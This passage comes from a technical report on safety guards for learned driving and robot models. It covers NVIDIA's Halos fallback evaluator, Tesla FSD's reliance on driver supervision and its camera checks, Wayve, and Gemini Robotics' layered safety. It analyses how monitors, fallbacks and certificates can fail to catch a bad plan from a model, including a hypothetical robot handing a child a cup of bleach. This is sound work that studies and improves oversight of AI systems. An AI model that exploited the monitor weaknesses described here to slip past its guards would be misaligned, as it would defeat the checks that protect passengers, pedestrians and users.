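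NHTSA has asked for some data of this kind. Its December 2025 letter required Waymo to state how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and to supply video of each incident, the paths the car was planning and an explanation of its decisions. NHTSA did not name the validation layer in any of its twelve requests, but a moment-by-moment record of planned paths might show whether anything tried to override them.

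Waymo's immediate remedy for floods and closed freeway lanes was to restrict where its cars may go. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood, and it took the fleet off freeways altogether. These conventional guards work whether or not the car can recognise deep water or a row of cones. While the freeway restriction lasts, Waymo's safety argument does not require the driving model or the validation layer to recognise a closed freeway lane.

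## NVIDIA Halos in cars

Waymo has not said what controls its cars after the validation layer rejects a path. NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, says that in its own system a learned model drives, and a second, conventional driving program takes over when a guard rejects the model's plan. NVIDIA markets this design, along with much else, under the name Halos.

Unlike an emergency brake, a second driving program can keep the car in its lane, follow traffic and stop at the next light. But the car must then decide, many times a second, which of the two programs should drive, and NVIDIA has published little about how its system makes that choice.

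### What Halos includes

When NVIDIA launched Halos in March 2025, Marco Pavone, the company's lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, explained why end-to-end driving needed a new approach. Engineers traditionally verify each component of a system and then reason about the combination, but an end-to-end model does not divide into components that they can verify separately.

In response, NVIDIA sells products ranging from chips to inspections. A 2026 NVIDIA post on robotaxi safety describes the software layers, most of which do not check the model's driving.

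| Part | What it does | Checks the model's driving on the road? |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Reference design for a car's computers and sensors | No |
| Halos Core | Operating system that keeps a fault in one program away from the car's controls | No |
| Halos SDK | Standard connections between sensors, driving software and vehicle | No |
| Halos Applications | Rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking | Yes |
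| Classical stack | Complete conventional driving program that runs beside the model | Yes |
| Safety Evaluation Framework | Tools for simulated testing and for assembling evidence of safety | No |
| AI Systems Inspection Lab | Inspects how other companies' products fit together with Halos | No |

The guards still depend on the operating system to keep programs separate on a shared chip, as the two virtual machines do on Nesti and colleagues' rover. With this separation, a crash in the learned model should not stop the program that has to replace it.

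NVIDIA's staff use "Halos" in more than one sense. Ksenia Se, who rode in a test car for the newsletter Turing Post, noticed that it sometimes meant the whole product range and sometimes only the classical guardrails beside the model. A carmaker that advertises Halos may therefore have bought the guardrails or just the operating system.

### One driving decision

In its product brief for Halos, NVIDIA (2025) includes a diagram of how the car arrives at a plan.

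1. Sensor data and the navigation route enter the system.
2. The end-to-end model turns them directly into a proposed plan.
3. The classical stack, which the brief calls the modular stack, works beside it in separate stages. Perception finds the objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path.
4. Safety guardrails assess the model's plan, with signals about anomalies and uncertainty as part of the process.
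5. The car's controls receive either the validated end-to-end plan or the fallback plan.

Se describes a case from the San Francisco ride. At a junction with a "no right on red" sign, the model might detect a gap in the traffic and propose to turn. The classical stack has a rule for that sign and blocks the turn. It also predicts the risk of a collision, among other checks.

The classical stack does its own perception, so it is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes than a checker that relies on the model's perception of the road. But the diagram shows both programs using the same sensor data, so glare that hides a sign from the cameras could hide it from both. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls the checks on its model "independent", but they can only be partly independent.

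Xinzhou Wu, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, said in The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026) that the car's onboard computer compares the two programs' trajectories at every frame, and the classical stack tries to verify that the model's trajectory is safe. He also said that classical stacks usually need several hundred milliseconds to get from sensor input to a plan, while NVIDIA's current model needs less than 100.

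That difference can be a problem for a guard, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 4 m in 300 milliseconds. If the classical stack in NVIDIA's cars is that slow, it checks a new plan against an older picture of the street. Suppose a cyclist swerves and the model steers away. The classical stack may not have registered the swerve yet, and could reject the correct manoeuvre as unnecessary. A fast emergency-braking function would help in some of these cases, but not when the right response is to steer.

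### The Alpamayo model

NVIDIA (2026) released Alpamayo 1 at CES in January. It is a VLA model with about 10 billion parameters that takes in video and produces a trajectory and a written account of its reasoning. According to Se, version 1.5 uses NVIDIA's 8.2-billion-parameter vision-language model Cosmos-Reason2 as its backbone and a smaller part to generate the trajectory. It also accepts instructions in plain language and answers questions.

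Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, argued for reasoning in his CES keynote (transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, 2026). Nobody can collect an example of everything that might happen on a road, but most strange scenes break down into ordinary ones that the car can already handle. A mattress on a motorway, for instance, combines a stationary obstacle, a lane change and traffic coming up behind. This approach works if the model identifies all the parts and can handle each of them.

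NVIDIA expects much of that knowledge to come from the backbone. Wu told The Verge that models trained on internet data help a car generalise even without driving data, and called this the main direction for driverless cars. In an interview with Hawkins (2026), *Nvidia’s head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, he compared the model to a teenager who reads the rule book and then practises for 20 hours. He wants a future model to learn from about that much data.

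Wu's plan relies much more on inherited behaviour than Waymo's system does, where the vision-language model only gives the planner hints. EMMA gives some reason to doubt the plan, since Gemini's weights alone did not let it beat a specialised planner over five seconds. But EMMA used a small model from 2024, so the result doesn't rule out the plan.

The written reasoning is hard to use as a safety check because, as with EMMA's rationales, it may have had no influence on the path. Wu calls the model a black box, and says that people can ask it what it is trying to do but still not know exactly what it is doing. Se lists the faithfulness of such explanations among the open problems. The guard therefore has to check the trajectory itself, though an engineer investigating an odd manoeuvre would still want the text.

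NVIDIA's statements conflict on whether Alpamayo drives any customer's car. The January release describes the models as large teachers that developers distil into smaller ones, "rather than running directly in-vehicle". According to Se's summary of NVIDIA's GitHub notice, Alpamayo also lacks redundant safety mechanisms and has not gone through automotive-grade validation. But the product page for DRIVE AV, the driving software that NVIDIA sells to carmakers, says Alpamayo is deployed on the software's end-to-end side.

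Wu's account probably resolves most of this. He said that current cars have too little computing power to reason in language, and that the model that can do so will come with the next generation of vehicles. Today's cars presumably run a smaller, related model under the Alpamayo brand. If so, they do not yet have the ability that Huang presented as the answer to rare events, and nobody outside NVIDIA can tell how much of the teacher model's knowledge the smaller one keeps.

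### When control passes to the classical stack

Huang told the CES audience that nobody could know Alpamayo was perfectly safe "until you drive it forever". NVIDIA therefore spent six or seven years building the second stack, which he described as fully traceable. A "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between the two stacks. Alpamayo drives when the evaluator is very confident that it can reason through the situation safely; otherwise, control goes back to what Huang called a simpler, safer guardrail system.

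Hawkins reports that in a video of a later test drive, Huang said of Alpamayo that "we don't know what it can't do". Huang said on both occasions that the model drives very well, but he has no demonstration that it is safe.

The keynote does not make clear whether the confidence estimate comes from the model itself or from separate software that assesses the model. The distinction matters because a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, particularly in scenes unlike its training data. For example, it might mistake a painted tunnel for a real one and still report high confidence.

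The other published descriptions suggest more than one test. The product brief mentions anomalies as well as uncertainty, which implies some check for unfamiliar input. Wu describes a comparison of trajectories, and Se describes fixed rules. Quartz, reporting on another San Francisco ride, writes that the system runs ten quick simulations of what may happen next and commits when eight of them produce the same safe move. This reporter's summary may be simplified or may describe only the planner.

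These tests have different weaknesses. A rule about turning on red works when the car has seen the sign. The ten simulations can agree and still be wrong, because they can all start from the same misreading of the street. EMMA's choice among 24 trajectories has the same flaw. Comparing the two stacks shows that they disagree but not which one is right. A well-built evaluator would combine several tests, and NVIDIA's may do so. None of the accounts gives a threshold, a handover rate, or how often the evaluator chooses wrongly.

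Relying on the model's confidence also departs from the Simplex design, in which Sha's monitor checks whether the fallback could still recover after the next command. A model can be rightly confident about driving through a tight gap between a bus and a row of parked cars, then lose that confidence when the bus pulls out. By then the car is alongside the bus, in a position that the classical stack would never have chosen and may not be able to escape. The Boeing 777 avoids this problem by keeping the sophisticated controller within the range that the simple one can handle. NVIDIA could do the same, and Wu's frame-by-frame check may amount to that, but a strict version would forbid some of the fluent driving that carmakers are paying for.

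It is also odd to give the hard cases to the simpler program. NVIDIA said in its January release that traditional designs, which separate perception and planning, can struggle in new or unusual situations, and those are the situations where the model is most likely to be unsure. NVIDIA could reply that the fallback only has to slow down and stop, even if it can't handle a strange scene well. That is a good answer for most city streets, but a poor one for the fast lane of a motorway or a railway crossing.

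An evaluator that errs on the side of caution can cause too many needless handovers. In a hypothetical example, the evaluator makes ten decisions a second and one plan in 100,000 is dangerous. It catches every dangerous plan but also rejects one good plan in 1,000. In 100,000 decisions, which take about 2.8 hours, it makes one necessary handover and about 100 needless ones, or one every 100 seconds. False alarms would come in clusters, so the driver would notice fewer separate events, but still far too many. To limit needless rejections to one an hour, the evaluator could reject only one good plan in 36,000. Loosening the test that much will usually let some dangerous plans through.

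Needless handovers can be dangerous as well as annoying. On the Quartz ride, the car came up behind a stopped delivery van with a bus approaching in the other lane, waited, and then steered out around the van. Either program alone might have handled this safely, one by passing the van and the other by waiting behind it. Switching halfway through would be worse than either, because a classical stack that planned to wait could stop the car in the path of the bus. The evaluator therefore has to consider the moment of the switch, including whether the new plan makes sense from the car's current position.

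Even a perfect handover would leave a gap in semantic safety, because the classical stack can enforce only the rules somebody wrote for it, such as the one for the sign at the junction. In scenes that no rule covers, like Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire, the car depends on the model having inherited the relevant knowledge from pretraining and acting on it.

### What the certificates cover

Carmakers grade the reliability of safety functions under ISO 26262, a standard for preventing harm from faulty electronics and software. Its integrity levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. According to the product brief, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's development process and its operating system, DriveOS 6.0, to ASIL D. NVIDIA says Halos Core, the successor to DriveOS, also complies with ASIL D.

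A certificate for an operating system is good evidence that programs run on time and that faults stay contained, but not that the programs make good decisions. If the driving model mistakes a flooded underpass for a wet road, an ASIL D operating system will still deliver the bad trajectory on time and uncorrupted.

NVIDIA's internal monitors do not fill this gap either. Ali Kani, the company's vice president for automotive, told Chen in *Q&A with NVIDIA* that the driving software contains tens of thousands of them. He compared them to the error-correcting codes in computer memory, which detect corrupted data. When a network misjudges a pedestrian's intentions, its data is usually intact, so this kind of check would miss the error.

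The certification status of the classical stack is less clear. On its DRIVE AV page, NVIDIA calls the stack safety-certified but doesn't name a certificate, a level or a certifier. Wu said that engineers can verify each of its components under ISO 26262. The product brief lists only an assessment of DRIVE AV by another testing company, TÜV Rheinland, against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. The evaluator isn't named in the brief's list of certificates either. The safety argument depends on the evaluator as much as on the classical stack, because the stack can't help if the evaluator leaves the model in charge.

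Huang made a much broader claim at CES, that every line of code in the Mercedes system is safety certified. Even if that is true, certifying the code does not certify the car's driving, because a neural network's behaviour comes from its learned parameters. Huang also mentioned the car's safety rating from NCAP, the crash-test programme. NVIDIA attributes that rating partly to active safety features, which are conventional guards that help to avoid accidents or make them less severe. The rating does not measure how well a learned model handles a busy junction.

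NVIDIA tests the model itself mainly in simulation. In January 2026 Wu told Quartz that the company ran a million tests a day across 100,000 scenarios, and by mid-year he told The Verge that it was looking at five million. Engineers rebuild recorded scenes and vary them, for example by making a pedestrian step out later. These tests are valuable for finding known kinds of error, but NVIDIA produces about ten versions of the model a day, and evidence about one version only partly applies to the next. The tests also cannot settle Huang's worry about what the model can't do, because the scenes come from recordings and engineers' imaginations.

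The inspection lab provides a limited outside view, because NVIDIA owns it and it inspects how partners' products work with NVIDIA's own. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited it, and the lab's reports can support a carmaker's application to a certifier.

### The Mercedes-Benz CLA

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a saloon, is the first car with both of NVIDIA's stacks. Its system, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, steers, brakes and changes lanes from the start of a journey to its destination, including in city traffic. It uses ten cameras, five radar sensors and 12 ultrasonic sensors. CBT News' *Mercedes-Benz to roll out urban assisted driving in Germany* (2026) classes it as Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, which means the driver must supervise at all times.

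Sources conflict on where customers can use it. Huang promised a US launch in the first quarter of 2026, while NVIDIA, in its written announcement from the same fair, expected one by the end of the year. CBT News reported that a limited American version was already on sale for $1,950. In October, La Rocco also wrote that the system had started in North America, in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*. But Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, which the company updated in November, gives the first half of 2027 for both Germany and the United States, "across all powertrain types". Most likely, Mercedes began with a restricted version on some cars and will release the full one next year.

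Mercedes already offers a system of the same name in China, but it works with the Chinese company Momenta there, so the system's record in China is not evidence about NVIDIA's evaluator. NVIDIA has nothing comparable to Waymo's 200 million driverless miles for judging the model and guard together.

In a supervised car, the software guards don't have to catch every error, because the driver is supposed to step in if the model errs and the evaluator misses it. Kani told Quartz that a Level 2 car is telling its driver "you cannot trust me". The reporter beside the driver nevertheless felt no worry and forgot for a while that a computer was in control. The reporter was only a passenger, but a driver who relaxes in the same way removes the last guard, and relaxing becomes more tempting the better the model usually drives.

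Se's test car sometimes hesitated or braked for no reason. Phantom braking could come from the model, the classical stack, or a needless switch between them, and a passenger cannot tell which. Wu told Quartz that in NVIDIA's own comparisons, drivers took over from its system about as often as from Tesla's. Even the actual rates would not isolate the evaluator's performance, because takeovers depend on the whole car and on how nervous the driver is.

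According to WardsAuto, Mercedes's earlier Drive Pilot was a Level 3 system, meaning that the car takes legal responsibility under specific conditions. It worked only up to 40 mph and only in California and Nevada. The new system can drive in far more situations, but the driver remains responsible.

### Robotaxis without a supervisor

At Level 4 a car drives without human supervision under defined conditions, so the classical stack no longer has a human driver as backup. NVIDIA and Mercedes plan a version of Mercedes's large saloon, the S-Class, that runs both stacks in parallel, and Uber is to offer rides in it. According to Quartz, Wu's schedule included a small trial in 2026 and an early robotaxi with a partner in 2027. In October 2026, *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* (Anderson, 2026) still described Mercedes as working towards Level 4 with NVIDIA's in-car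 computer.

The planned hardware has two of NVIDIA's newer Thor computers, so that one can continue if the other fails, and adds lidar, which the CLA lacks. Wu says that after any single failure a Level 4 car must still be able to reach a safe place and pull over. Extra sensors and computers help when parts break or cameras miss an object, but they help less with the evaluator's main difficulty, recognising a bad plan from a model whose sensors and computer are all working.

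NVIDIA has a commercial reason to present that difficulty as manageable. Wu told The Verge that the company hopes to earn a percentage of the revenue from every autonomous mile. Huang called the CLA the only car with both kinds of stack, although Hawkins points out that other developers combine learned driving with explicit safety rules.

Many of the robotaxis on NVIDIA's hardware will not use NVIDIA's driving model. In Munich, for example, Uber and the software company Autobrains are preparing a service that runs Autobrains' AI on Hyperion. That AI may run on NVIDIA's operating system, but the cars will have a second driving program that can take over only if Autobrains builds or buys one.

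## Tesla and Wayve: end-to-end driving models

Tesla and Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, each let a single end-to-end network do most of the driving, so they are the developers most likely to have dispensed with an extensive guard. Tesla keeps some automatic guards, including emergency braking and a check on its cameras, but its safety argument for the cars it sells to the public depends mostly on the human driver.

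### What Tesla replaced and what it kept

Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said the company uses one network, trained as a whole, instead of separate modules and hand-written planning rules. His conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), covered the model behind both the robotaxis and Full Self-Driving (FSD), the system in customers' cars.

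Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for European approval of FSD, says that the network is trained to imitate high-quality human driving and that it learned safe distances and traffic rules this way. On this account, Tesla relies on what the network learned from driving rather than on knowledge inherited from a web-trained backbone, so its design is weaker evidence about inherited behaviour than NVIDIA's or Waymo's.

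Tesla's cars still have separate safety functions. Automatic emergency braking is the most important, and others steer the car back into its lane or cut acceleration at low speed when something is in front. Emergency braking also works while the network drives. Between January and October 2025, it activated 67,434 times over 1.9 billion miles of FSD driving in North America, or about once every 28,000 miles. Tesla cites these figures because the braking activated four to six times as often when people drove its cars themselves on the same classes of road. But unless an activation under FSD was a false alarm, the network had not avoided the danger in time.

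Emergency braking acts only when a collision is imminent, so it won't stop a car from running a red light at an empty junction. It also depends on the same cameras as the network. Tesla is much less clear about whether anything checks each planned path, as Waymo's validation layer does. The "context-aware system limits" that Tesla lists among FSD's safety measures might include such a check.

### The check on the cameras

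More is known about a check on the network's input, because NHTSA has been investigating it. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, it introduced software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and then warn the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) names two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA asks Tesla for their training data, thresholds and error counts, so both are presumably learned classifiers.

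NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Emergency braking that uses the same cameras could easily fail in the same conditions.

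A camera check that warns too often bothers drivers, but a driver who misses a quieter alert won't know to take over. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The agency also asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce needless braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real hazards.

### The driver as guard

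Tesla calls the version of FSD in customers' cars FSD (Supervised). Like the system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, it is Level 2, so the driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla argues that judging FSD only by how well it drives would be a "fundamental mischaracterization" of its safety design, which also includes driver education and driver monitoring. If the driver stops paying attention, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings and eventually slows to a stop.

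RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, relied on similar reasoning when it approved the system. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that FSD is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. RDW therefore attributes much of the system's safety to the driver and to the software that keeps the driver attentive.

In Simplex terms, the driver is both the monitor and the fallback. But an automatic check can examine a planned path before the car follows it, whereas a driver mostly has to judge from what the car is already doing. If a car approaching a red light at 50 km/h brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², it has to start about 39 m before the stop line. A driver who brakes hard, at 6 m/s², can still stop from 16 m. The car travels between those two points in 1.6 seconds, and in that time the driver has to notice that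 it isn't slowing, decide that it won't, and press the brake. A driver who stepped in earlier would interrupt many stops that the network was about to make.

Slower reactions also require a larger gap. In the earlier example using Mobileye's formula, a car with a response time of half a second needed a gap of 40 m. With a response time of two seconds, it would need 91 m.

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers reports of cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. The agency is investigating whether such moves, when unexpected, "forestall the driver's supervision" by leaving drivers too little time to react.

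Driver inattention is a separate problem. NHTSA investigated Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, and reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot to add stronger controls.

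Tesla has evidence that drivers using FSD do better. Across 513 million lane changes, the monitoring system had issued a warning in the preceding seven seconds in only 2.5 per cent of cases, though that is still about 13 million lane changes. The low rate is reassuring, but a camera can measure where drivers are looking more easily than whether they are ready to act. Tesla asked European regulators to let FSD start manoeuvres regardless of the driver state it detects. A more cautious design would postpone optional lane changes until the driver was attentive again. Tesla could reply that the lane changes are safe anyway, since it counted 99 per cent fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes under FSD than when people drove.

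Some of Tesla's publicity encourages the inattention that its monitoring is supposed to prevent. The examples in NHTSA's letter include Elon Musk's reply to a driver who asked about texting while using FSD ("Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes") and a video Musk shared of someone making espresso at the wheel.

Drivers can also make things worse by intervening. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports that the driver overrode the network before the crash. Similarly, a safety layer that can always override the driving policy can replace a good decision with a bad one.

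### Robotaxis with and without a monitor

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). It began offering rides without monitors in January 2026, but some cars still had them in October, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). In a February filing quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026), Tesla told California that its service there used FSD (Supervised) with a licensed driver at the wheel.

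| Type of service | Who can intervene |
|---|---|
| Customers' cars | The driver |
| California ride service (February 2026) | A licensed driver in the car, with remote operators as a further layer |
| Robotaxi with a monitor | The monitor and remote operators |
| Robotaxi without a monitor | Remote operators |

The last group now includes the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Stanciuc (2026) reported that the car began carrying passengers in Austin in September, in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*. NHTSA is separately investigating the data that Tesla used to certify the car.

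Tesla's safety argument for customers' cars depends on the driver's supervision. For robotaxis with no driver or monitor, the argument has to rest on the network, the automatic checks and the remote staff. Tesla may have added further checks to the robotaxis, which run a modified version of FSD, but it has said little about them.

Remote staff are poorly placed to catch a sudden mistake. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's analysis of federal crash reports, Motorhead (2026) found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Remote operators seem to be an imperfect fallback for cars that get stuck.

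### Wayve

Wayve sells its model to companies such as Nissan, so part of any guard may belong to the carmaker. In slides in *Driving Change*, Fabris (2025) contrasts Wayve's end-to-end system with conventional driving software and shows a sequence of products. In the first, the driver can let go of the wheel but must watch the road. Later versions let the driver look away, and the last has no driver. Wayve therefore starts with the same guard as Tesla, a driver watching the road, and has to replace it by the last product.

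Wayve has published less than Waymo or NVIDIA about how it would put a conventional safety layer around its driving model. It runs a safety project with the University of Warwick that, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, covers scenario generation, architecture, model evaluation and simulator validation. The architecture work could well include an independent check on the model's output. Wayve has also advertised for someone to run the safety programme for its robotaxi operations with partners, but the programme's technical content isn't public.

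The test car in the Driving Vision News (2026) ride report had cameras with overlapping views, which gives some protection if one fails. A European production car would also have automatic emergency braking, because EU law requires it. Neither fact shows how much Nissan checks the model's decisions, or what Uber, Wayve's robotaxi partner, contributes to safety.

Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* recounts that in Wayve's first demonstration, a safety driver occasionally corrected the system as it learned to drive in a day. The corrections were part of the training. Cao and colleagues pointed out that an automatic guard can instead impede training if it hides the consequences of bad proposals from the policy.

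### The dispute over hand-written rules

Teslarati reports that Elluswamy's example of a decision that is hard to write down is whether to drive around a puddle. Doing so may mean crossing the centre line, which a rule against crossing it would forbid. Engineers would then add an exception for puddles, and others for parked vans and fallen branches, and each exception can conflict with the rest. Waymo's school bus fault may be an example of such a conflict, since its cars put clearing the way for priority vehicles above staying stopped.

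Safety rules can also block a better action. Tesla says that the United Nations regulation for driver-assistance systems prevents FSD from taking "intuitive and safe actions", and it asked for exemptions, including one from the limit on sideways acceleration. A limit that keeps passengers comfortable in a roundabout could prevent a car from swerving sharply around a child. A safety layer that brakes when nothing is wrong risks a rear-end collision, and drivers learn to ignore it.

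These are good arguments against planning a whole journey with rules, but they are weaker against a few firm limits. Very few situations, for example, justify entering a junction on red. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it knew of six crashes in which a Tesla on FSD had entered a junction against a red light, four of them with injuries. In some cases the car had come to a complete stop before driving on. If it had correctly identified the signal, a simple rule against entering on red would have kept it there. However, some drivers complained that the car had failed to detect the signal's colour or had displayed it wrongly, and in those cases the rule would not have helped.

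Speed limits are harder, because good drivers sometimes exceed them. Tesla asked European regulators to let FSD do so when surrounding traffic is faster. Tesla examined a sample of 708 cases where FSD exceeded the limit it had detected, and found that in 98 per cent of the high-speed cases FSD drove no faster than the median car nearby. Keeping up with traffic is reasonable on a motorway, where a car much slower than the rest is a hazard. Outside a school, however, the other cars may be speeding too, and the limit is there to protect children.

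NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 cars and cites three videos and no crashes. By mid-October, NHTSA had not decided whether to investigate fully. If the allegation is right, the cars may be missing signs, following a learned habit of keeping up with traffic, or speeding for some other reason. If the cause is the habit, a firm speed cap in school zones would help, and it would delay passengers by a minute at most.

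### Crash figures and their denominators

Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than when people drive its cars with the standard safety functions. The comparison covers different classes of road and uses about 1.9 billion miles with FSD and 25 billion without. But Tesla could not adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or route difficulty, and drivers choose when to turn FSD on. The figures also cover the network and a supervising driver together, so they leave out the network's mistakes that the driver corrected.

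Tesla's European tests suggest that FSD's emergency-braking rate may depend heavily on the supervising driver. Tesla told its test drivers to intervene as little as possible. On small local roads, their cars triggered emergency braking 683 times per million miles, about the same as the 654 for Tesla's European customers driving themselves. In North America, where customers supervise FSD, the rate on such roads was only a sixth of that for manual driving, possibly because customers intervene before emergency braking activates. But the 683 figure comes from just 37 activations, and on faster European roads FSD did far better than human drivers.

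RDW says that nearly 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands have driven about 24 million km with FSD without relevant incidents. That distance takes roughly 500,000 hours at 30 miles an hour. At the human rate Mobileye uses, one death per million hours, ordinary drivers would also be more likely than not to drive that long without a fatal crash. The ETSC, a European road safety group, has asked for evidence that FSD adds benefits beyond the emergency braking and lane keeping the EU already requires.

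Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. The robotaxi rate is almost nine times as high, but the human figure leaves out many minor collisions that people don't report to the police and that a robotaxi company may have to report.

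Motorhead later counted 24 crashes in nearly two million driverless miles up to the end of September, about one every 83,000 miles, and argued that the service was getting less safe. Monthly crashes did rise in August and September, but so did mileage. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* gives the total Tesla announced in July. If both mileage figures cover the same kind of driving, driverless cars crashed about once every 42,000 miles up to then and once every 107,000 miles afterwards.

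The FSD investigations don't provide crash rates either. NHTSA's 2025 inquiry into traffic violations began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, among 2.88 million cars. These figures don't include the distance driven on FSD, and many drivers never file a complaint. In the low-visibility inquiry, NHTSA found that Tesla may have under-reported crashes because of gaps in its data. NHTSA had already opened an audit in 2025 into why Tesla was submitting crash reports late.

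Comparing these numbers with Waymo's would not show which architecture is safer. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as a validation layer, and they drive in busy city centres. Tesla's newer service areas exclude such areas, according to a Reuters report quoted by Live in the Future. Isolating a guard's effect would require running the same network on the same routes with and without the guard. Tesla's emergency-braking figures come closest to such a test, but they measure only how often that guard acted, not how many crashes it prevented.

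## Gemini Robotics: physical safety and semantic safety

The guards in cars mostly check for collisions and traffic violations. A robot in a kitchen can also hurt someone by giving the wrong thing to the wrong person. Google DeepMind, which builds robot policies from Gemini models, has published an approach that relies largely on conventional controllers for physical safety and largely on the models themselves for semantic safety. Its robots are therefore a good case for studying whether a backbone's safety training still works once the backbone controls a robot arm.

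### The division of labour

*Gemini Robotics* (March 2025) introduced two models based on Gemini 2.0. Gemini Robotics-ER, short for "embodied reasoning", is a vision-language model that answers questions about a scene, points to objects and suggests how to grasp them. Gemini Robotics, built on Gemini Robotics-ER, is a VLA model that controls the robot. In the later system, described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the ER model plans a task and passes instructions for each step to the VLA model, which carries them out.

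The team describes three layers of safety:

1. The Gemini backbone comes with training against harmful conversation, such as hate speech, improper medical advice and the disclosure of personal details. The robot models start from Gemini's trained weights, so they inherit this training.
2. The models reason about whether an action is safe in its context. In version 1.5 this includes thinking about safety before acting.
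3. Low-level controllers avoid collisions, keep the robot stable and limit contact forces.

The second layer needs a model because semantic hazards are hard to list. The team's examples include putting a soft toy on a hot stove, serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and pointing a knife at a person. An engineer could write a rule for each of these and still miss others. Physical limits are fewer, and sensors can measure most of them.

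The team writes that, for physical safety, VLA models need to be connected to safety-critical controllers, which vary with the hardware and surroundings, and that its earlier research prototyped such connections. A humanoid that can fall over needs a different controller from an arm bolted to a table, and the team has adapted its model to both kinds of robot. The robot maker is therefore presumably responsible for much of the third layer, whereas Waymo develops its driving model and validation layer together.

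The description of version 1.5 mentions "triggering" low-level safety systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. The wording leaves unclear whether collision avoidance runs all the time and the model can also call on it, or whether it runs only when the model triggers it. In the first case, it is a conventional guard. In the second, collision avoidance stays off if the model overlooks a person.

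Google DeepMind released two more generations of Gemini Robotics in 2026. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced whole-body control and teamwork, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented a reasoning model with a better understanding of video. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a VLA model with improved dexterity, reliability and safety. According to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026), the model is meant for unstructured, real-world environments. Whole-body control makes the third layer more important, because a robot that moves its legs and torso can fall on someone. Better video understanding could help the second layer, since many hazards develop over several seconds.

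### A cup of bleach

Suppose a parent pours bleach into a cup to clean the sink, then tells a robot to give their daughter the cup on the counter. The parent means a cup of juice further along the counter, but the robot takes the nearer cup, which holds the bleach. It carries the cup slowly to the child and lets go once she has a firm grip. The arm never bumps into her or exceeds its force or speed limits.

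The low-level controllers would detect no fault. They would even make the handover smoother, since a steady arm keeps the bleach from spilling.

Gemini's training on conversation probably wouldn't help either. If the child asked whether she could drink bleach, the robot would very likely tell her not to. But the parent's instruction contains nothing harmful, and the robot could make a friendly remark while handing over the cup without breaking any content policy.

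The ER model has the best chance of preventing the harm. It would have to recognise that the cup contains bleach, link bleach with poisoning, infer that a small child is likely to drink it, and then refuse or ask which cup the parent meant. The backbone almost certainly contains the necessary knowledge about bleach and children. Recognising the bleach is harder, because bleach in a cup looks like water. The model would need a clue, such as an open bottle beside the cup or a memory of the parent pouring it, and without one a careful person might make the same mistake.

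The VLA model is a weaker backstop because it receives the task in pieces. The ER model might send it instructions to pick up the blue cup, move to the child, and then hold out the cup, and none of these steps is dangerous by itself. The team also describes the VLA model as smaller, mainly optimised for producing actions, and more limited in its understanding of the world.

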